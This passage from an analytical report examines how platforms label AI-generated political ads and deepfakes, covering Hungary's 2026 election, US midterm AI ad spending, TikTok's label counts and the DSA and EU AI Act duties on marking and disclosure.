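Meta also treated identical videos differently. On 6 February, one of the war pages launched ten ads with the same film of a young father conscripted and killed in battle. Meta removed five within four days as violent content, while the other five ran until 23 February. Another video appeared on a newly created page on the day Meta finished removing it from the first. A single ad there ran until 24 March and reached 76,831 users, roughly the number of voters in the constituency. The Oversight Board found the same weakness in Meta's handling of ordinary posts, but here the company had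 reviewed the ads, taken payment for them and classified most as political.

Meta's public ad archive doesn't record AI labels, so it is unknown whether any of these ads carried one. Voltsichina and colleagues could not establish whether voters saw a notice even on one page's photorealistic video of two real candidates. Researchers can use the archive to count how often Meta removes ads, but they have to see an ad in a feed to check its label.

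The evidence on ordinary posts is better, though it covers only three pages. The Hungarian fact-checking organisation Lakmusz reported three Facebook pages to Meta for publishing unlabelled AI videos of political figures, and cited Meta's labelling policy. Meta removed two, did nothing about the third and labelled none of the videos. Removal may have been justified on other grounds, such as a false identity, but the outcomes don't match Meta's stated preference for labels over removal. Meta's inaction on the third page is the clearest failure, because it had received a specific report.

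Meta still did better than Google on reported ads. Political Capital, a Budapest research institute, recorded that Meta removed 61% of the ads the institute reported. The institute sent Google 15 ads nearly identical to ones Meta had taken down, and Google neither replied nor removed any. Those 15 ads promoted a government petition, so Google's inaction shows how it enforced its ban on political ads, not how it handled AI.

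Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026) also says AI-generated videos appear to pass the platforms' filters more easily. In one such ad, a group close to the government invented a phone call between the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, and the president of the European Commission. The ad ran in 15 versions and reached hundreds of thousands of users before Meta removed it. The claim about filters is plausible, since a filter that looks for known politicians and slogans could miss an invented soldier or a talking fox. But Political Capital does not compare removal rates for AI-generated and other ads, which would be needed to confirm it.

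Both sides in Hungary's 2026 election campaign left AI content unlabelled in their ordinary posts. According to The Sun Malaysia's *AI content spreads in Hungary ahead of 2026 elections*, AFP found several realistic-looking AI posts without clear labels from Prime Minister Viktor Orbán and his allies, and a fake photo of Magyar in combat uniform on Magyar's own channels. Beyond the official accounts, Lee and Roache (2026), in *Influence Campaign on TikTok Uses AI Videos to Boost Hungary’s Orbán*, identified 34 anonymous TikTok accounts with hundreds of AI videos that favoured the prime minister. An audit like the French one would have missed all 34 accounts.

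Orbán's party, Fidesz, lost heavily even though its side used AI videos most intensively. The ads still reached their audience, so the loss doesn't show that the platforms enforced their policies well, and neither does the quiet of the 2024 elections.

### The American midterms of 2026

Political ads are still legal on the large platforms in the United States, and AI has become common in them. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, put spending on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms at $187 million. That is more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 cycle, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026).

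A week before the vote on 3 November, Wesleyan had counted 220 ads made at least partly with AI, and only 27% of them carried any disclaimer about it, according to *You Believe What You See, And This Election Is Built Around It* (2026) by the American law firm Jones Walker.

The 27% isn't comparable to the Dutch 32%, because it covers only disclaimers that sponsors put in their ads, whereas most of the Dutch disclosures were labels from platforms. An ad without a disclaimer could still have had a notice from Google or Meta next to it. The 27% does show how rarely American campaigns declare AI use in the ad itself. A disclaimer in the ad is also the only disclosure that stays with a clip when someone copies it elsewhere.

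Many of those campaigns broke no law. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the lack of disclosure on a patchwork of state rules. About 30 states have laws on deepfakes in campaign ads, and not all of them require a disclaimer, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Platforms' rules matter more in the remaining states, because state law there doesn't require campaigns to disclose deepfakes.

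The strategists whom NHPR interviewed thought the ads had done little to sway voters, partly because so many were absurd. One showed Democratic politicians in Greek armour inside a Trojan horse. Over 90% of the ad money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. The strategists could only judge the ads' effect, not measure it, because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done with conventional ads. One Republican strategist expected AI ads to be indistinguishable from real footage by 2028, when viewers could no longer rely on absurdity as a warning.

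Even an absurd ad with a disclaimer can confuse people. In a North Carolina state senate race, Michael Lee's campaign ran an ad showing an AI-generated version of his opponent, yoga studio owner Jessica Bichler, in physically impossible poses. The ad carried an AI disclaimer, and Lee said voters were smart enough to recognise a parody. Bichler said supporters had asked her how Lee got into her studio and why she had agreed to let him film her.

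## What platforms report and what regulators have enforced

Platforms publish counts of labelled videos and removed posts, but these counts don't show what share of AI-generated posts get a label. EU law doesn't set a minimum share. Its most specific duties apply to companies that make AI generators and to people who use them professionally. Very large platforms have a looser duty to reduce risks on their services.

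### TikTok's running total

In November 2025, TikTok (2025) said its efforts had helped label over 1.3 billion videos. By July 2026 the total had passed 3 billion, according to ChannelX (2026). Both totals include labels that creators added.

TikTok's count of 1.3 billion labelled videos is a running total that may include videos their uploaders have since deleted and videos TikTok labelled by mistake. Fast Forward's *TikTok Lets You Filter Out Its Billion AI Videos* compared the 1.3 billion with TikTok's 100 million daily uploads and concluded that AI-generated videos were a small percentage of the total. But the 1.3 billion accumulated over much more than a day and excludes unlabelled AI-generated videos.

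The increase between the two totals is more informative. TikTok's total grew by about 1.7 billion in just under eight months, or roughly 7 million labels a day. To turn this into label coverage, we also need to know how many uploads were AI-generated:

coverage = labels per day / (uploads per day × share of uploads that are AI-generated)

The table assumes 100 million uploads a day and covers three possible shares. It also assumes that every label was correct and was applied to a new video.

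| Share of uploads that are AI-generated | AI-generated uploads per day | Label coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 million | 70% |
| 20% | 20 million | 35% |
| 50% | 50 million | 14% |

The same count of labels can therefore result from good or very poor enforcement. Growth in the count is just as ambiguous. If AI-generated uploads tripled while the share that TikTok labelled halved, it would still apply 50% more labels than before.

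TikTok has not published the missing share alongside these totals, and outside estimates can't replace it. Tubefilter cites a finding by Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, that more than half of the posts TikTok recommends to new accounts are low-effort AI-generated videos. This finding describes what TikTok shows new users, which may be very different from what people upload.

TikTok also reported removing 86 million fake accounts in the first three months of 2026. Tubefilter presents this as part of a crackdown on accounts that misuse AI. The figure is a poor measure of labelling enforcement, because it can include fake accounts that posted no AI-generated media and excludes genuine accounts that posted undeclared deepfakes.

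TikTok could estimate what share of AI-generated videos it labels by reviewing a random sample of uploads. If 5% of uploads are AI-generated, a sample of 20,000 videos, or 0.02% of one day's uploads, would contain about 1,000 AI-generated ones. That is enough to estimate the labelled share to within about 3 percentage points. Reviewers would still miss some convincing fakes, but TikTok could give them markers and account histories that outside auditors can't see.

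### Reports under the disinformation code

The EU's voluntary disinformation code became the Code of Conduct on Disinformation in 2025 and is now a benchmark for how well platforms meet their DSA duties on disinformation. Its signatories include Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues. Signatories have committed to maintain policies against prohibited manipulative uses of generative AI, including by warning users and proactively detecting such content.

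Signatories also report on their actions, but the form they used for the 2024 European Parliament elections did not call for a coverage rate. The form appears in *Code of Practice on Disinformation*, the research group AI Forensics' own report for April to July 2024. Signatories use it to describe each action and indicate its impact, with metrics "when available". According to the instructions, readers should not automatically treat missing information as a shortfall, because services respond to elections in different ways.

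That is reasonable for a form that covers everything from search engines to research groups, but it lets a platform describe its labelling policy at length without reporting how many AI-generated posts the policy missed.

AI Forensics estimated in its report that Meta's moderation caught less than 5% of undeclared political ads. Although it doesn't concern AI, this is a more useful kind of figure because it is a share of all the ads on which Meta should have acted. Meta has far more data than an outside group and could publish a similar estimate for AI labels.

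### What the DSA Transparency Database leaves out

The DSA requires platforms to tell users why they have moderated a post. Platforms also send each explanation, called a *statement of reasons*, to a public database run by the European Commission. The database shows very little about labels, even though it should be the best place to compare how platforms treat AI-generated media.

Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to filter the four platforms' entries for labelling decisions. Entries can be filtered for "synthetic media", but only Instagram and X seem to use that tag, and only Instagram's data allowed a meaningful breakdown. Between January 2025 and September 2026, 9.31% of Instagram's entries concerned content it had tagged as synthetic media, and it had removed or demoted 99.97% of that content.

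Out of every million statements, about 93,100 would concern synthetic media, and all but about 28 of those would record a removal or demotion. The 99.97% covers only the decisions that Instagram logged under this tag. It doesn't measure how much of the synthetic media on Instagram was acted on, because a post that Instagram never noticed has no statement. The 9.31% is likewise a share of statements, not of Instagram posts.

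At most 0.03% of the tagged decisions could have been labels. Yet about a third of the Instagram posts in the Maastricht audit carried an AI label, so Instagram evidently doesn't record most of its labels under this tag. Someone relying on the database alone would conclude that Instagram almost never labels AI-generated media.

The high rate of removals and demotions doesn't necessarily conflict with Meta's 2024 decision to prefer labels over removal. Instagram may have removed much of this content because it was fraudulent or sexual, and the tag records only that it was synthetic. The figure also counts demotions together with removals, although users can still find demoted posts.

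Rijsbosch and colleagues recommend that platforms publish more data on labelling in the database, in a standard form. A filter for labels would be a good start. To measure coverage, researchers would still need to estimate how many AI-generated posts had no label, which they can't do from a log of decisions.

### Who has to label what under EU law

The EU's AI Act covers the generation of AI media, and its DSA covers the spread of that media on platforms. The AI Act distinguishes *providers*, which develop AI systems and offer them to others, from *deployers*, which use those systems. The table lists the main rules, as Rijsbosch and colleagues describe them.

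| Rule | Who it applies to | What it covers | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 35(1)(k) | Very large platforms | Marking deepfakes prominently and giving users an easy way to indicate them | One possible way to reduce risk, not a fixed duty |
| European Commission's 2024 election guidelines | Very large platforms | Labelling deepfakes clearly and keeping the labels when users reshare posts | Recommendation |
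| DSA, Article 14 | Platforms | Enforcing their own terms, including any labelling rules for users | Binding |
| AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of AI generators | Putting machine-readable markers in the output | Binding |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Deployers | Visibly disclosing deepfakes | Binding, except for personal, non-professional use |

Under the DSA, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to elections or public security. Their measures must be reasonable, proportionate and effective, given the state of the art, but in principle need not include labels. The election guidelines and the disinformation code make clear that platforms are expected to label AI-generated media, but neither they nor the DSA sets a coverage rate or a detection method. All four platforms in the Maastricht audit at least let users label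 their own posts, as Article 35(1)(k) envisages.

The DSA's wording also covers more kinds of fake media than the AI Act's, because it includes media generated or manipulated with any technique. It would cover the flight-simulator footage that TikTok users saw as an Iranian attack on an Israeli jet, which falls outside the AI Act's disclosure duty because no AI system made it.

### Why platforms mostly fall outside the AI Act's duties

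According to the law firm Covington, the European Commission's draft guidelines explained that a platform that only passes on other people's AI-generated media isn't a deployer under the AI Act, because it has no "authority" over the AI system that made the media. The draft only encouraged platforms to preserve markers and labels. The final guidelines revised parts of the draft, and Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) lists intermediaries among the parties whose position they clarify.

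Under the draft's interpretation, platforms that strip Content Credentials from uploads, as most did in the Maastricht test, ignore official encouragement but don't break the AI Act. A platform company can still be a provider of its own AI tools. For example, Meta must mark images people make with Meta AI, but Article 50 doesn't require it to label a Midjourney image someone posts on Instagram.

The exemption for personal use leaves another gap, because many people post deepfakes as private individuals and the disclosure duty may not apply to them. A political party or company that posts a deepfake in the course of its work would find it harder to claim the exemption.

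The legal scholars Feltes and Kumkar (2026), cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues, argue that a deployer's illegal failure to disclose a deepfake is unlikely to oblige the platform to remove the post.

China and California also legally require marking and disclosure of AI-generated media. China's internet regulator issued its labelling measures in 2025, and California amended its AI transparency law the same year through AB 853. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that obligations from other jurisdictions might help define what the DSA should require of platforms.

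### The dates on which the duties began

The EU AI Act's transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems on the market before that date until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. Deployers' duty to disclose deepfakes was not delayed.

The two Luma files in the Maastricht upload test of 21 September contained no machine-readable marker. Because of the delay, Luma still had more than two months to comply if its generator was already on the EU market before August. A similar file made after 2 December would be much stronger evidence of a breach.

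According to GeekWeek's *Unia rozszerza zakazy dla AI. Gigantyczne kary za łamanie przepisów*, providers don't have to add markers to material generated before 2 August 2026, although the authorities recommend doing so where feasible. People can keep reposting those files, so platforms will have to identify unmarked ones by other means.

Some new output is also exempt. The European Commission says the marking duty doesn't apply when an AI system only assists with standard editing, or to material used solely within a closed production process, such as unfinished film footage. The editing exemption could reduce false labels on retouched photographs if software companies stop adding markers for minor corrections, though the exemption doesn't require them to stop.

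The European Commission's guidelines explain these distinctions, but their legal status was still provisional when they came out. The Commission approved their content on 20 July, but they would apply only after formal adoption in all languages, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). Its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, lists them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. The delay did not postpone the duties, because those come from the AI Act.

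Companies can also follow a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains that the Commission has recognised the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that choose another method must show that it meets the requirements of Article 50.

### Breaking a platform's terms and breaking the law

An unlabelled deepfake can break a platform's terms, the law, both or neither. Suppose a private individual in Spain makes a realistic AI video of a flood and posts it for fun without declaring it:

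- On TikTok, the user breaks the platform's rule on disclosure but probably not the AI Act, because of the exemption for personal use.
- On X, the user breaks no general disclosure rule, although X could still treat the video as deceptive media.
- If the user posts a still image on Instagram instead, Instagram's disclosure rule doesn't apply, and the AI Act's duty probably doesn't either.
- If a political party posts the video, the party probably has to disclose the use of AI under the AI Act, whichever platform it uses.

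A pattern of missed posts could be evidence that the platform had broken the DSA, either by failing to enforce its own terms or by taking inadequate measures against systemic risks. One missed post would not be enough to prove a breach in any of these cases.

Because platforms have a duty to enforce their own terms, a platform could reduce its legal exposure under that duty by asking less of its users. X, which has almost no disclosure rule, has less to enforce than TikTok, whose rule is broad. The duty to reduce systemic risks discourages this approach, because the risk from an unlabelled deepfake remains when a platform narrows its terms.

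TikTok says publicly that it reads Content Credentials, but it missed both OpenAI files in the Maastricht test. This failure doesn't clearly breach TikTok's terms, because they cover what users must declare. A regulator could still cite it to argue that TikTok's measures are ineffective. Instagram labelled both files, so TikTok would find it hard to argue that recognising them was beyond the state of the art.

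Rijsbosch and colleagues don't judge whether the platforms comply with the law, because they can't see the platforms' internal systems, their discussions with regulators or everything they have deleted, and because the DSA's expectations are open to interpretation. Their finding that only a third of the deepfakes under general keywords had labels is evidence of weak coverage but doesn't prove a violation.

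The timing of the European election audits further limits what they can show about the law. Researchers collected the French, Polish, Dutch and Hungarian posts before August 2026, so none of them could have broken Article 50.

### What regulators have done and can do

Regulators have used their powers to obtain information that platforms did not volunteer. Australia's eSafety Commissioner made X disclose how many safety engineers it had cut, and the European Commission asked X about its shrinking moderation team. Regulators could ask similar questions to get figures missing from platforms' reports, such as an internal estimate of label coverage or the usual delay before a label appears.

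In 2025, the Commission and the EU's board of national digital regulators identified AI-generated content as a growing contributor to systemic risks, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues. This makes it harder for a platform to claim it didn't know about the problem, but it isn't a finding against any company. In its 2024 report under the disinformation code, AI Forensics called for infringement proceedings against Meta over a pro-Russian influence operation in political ads. Such proceedings would test Meta's handling of risk more broadly, not just its AI labels.

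The AI Act gives regulators more specific powers over the companies that make and use AI systems. The 2026 regulation sets out how the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for certain AI systems, can enforce the rules:

1. The office can demand information and access to a system, order a company to keep documents, and inspect its premises.
2. The company can offer commitments, which the office can make binding.
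3. Before deciding that a company has broken the rules, the office must send it preliminary findings.
4. The office can then order the company to comply within a set period and impose a fine.
5. If the company still doesn't comply, the office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or worldwide turnover.

The maximum fine for missing machine-readable markers is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. Smaller companies have lower limits.

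Since 2 December, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Violations carry the Act's highest fines, which Jarovsky puts at up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a general-purpose image generator can fall under the ban if such output is reasonably foreseeable and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Labelling the output doesn't make it lawful, because the rule on intimate images depends on consent.

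Cases against older generators for missing markers will take time. The marking duty for those systems began only on 2 December 2026, and the AI Office must investigate and hear from the company before it can impose a fine. It has five years from the end of a continuing infringement to act. It must publish the company's name and any penalty when it reaches a decision, so outsiders will be able to count the cases it brings against generators, but they won't be able to work out from them how many deepfakes Instagram or TikTok left unlabelled.
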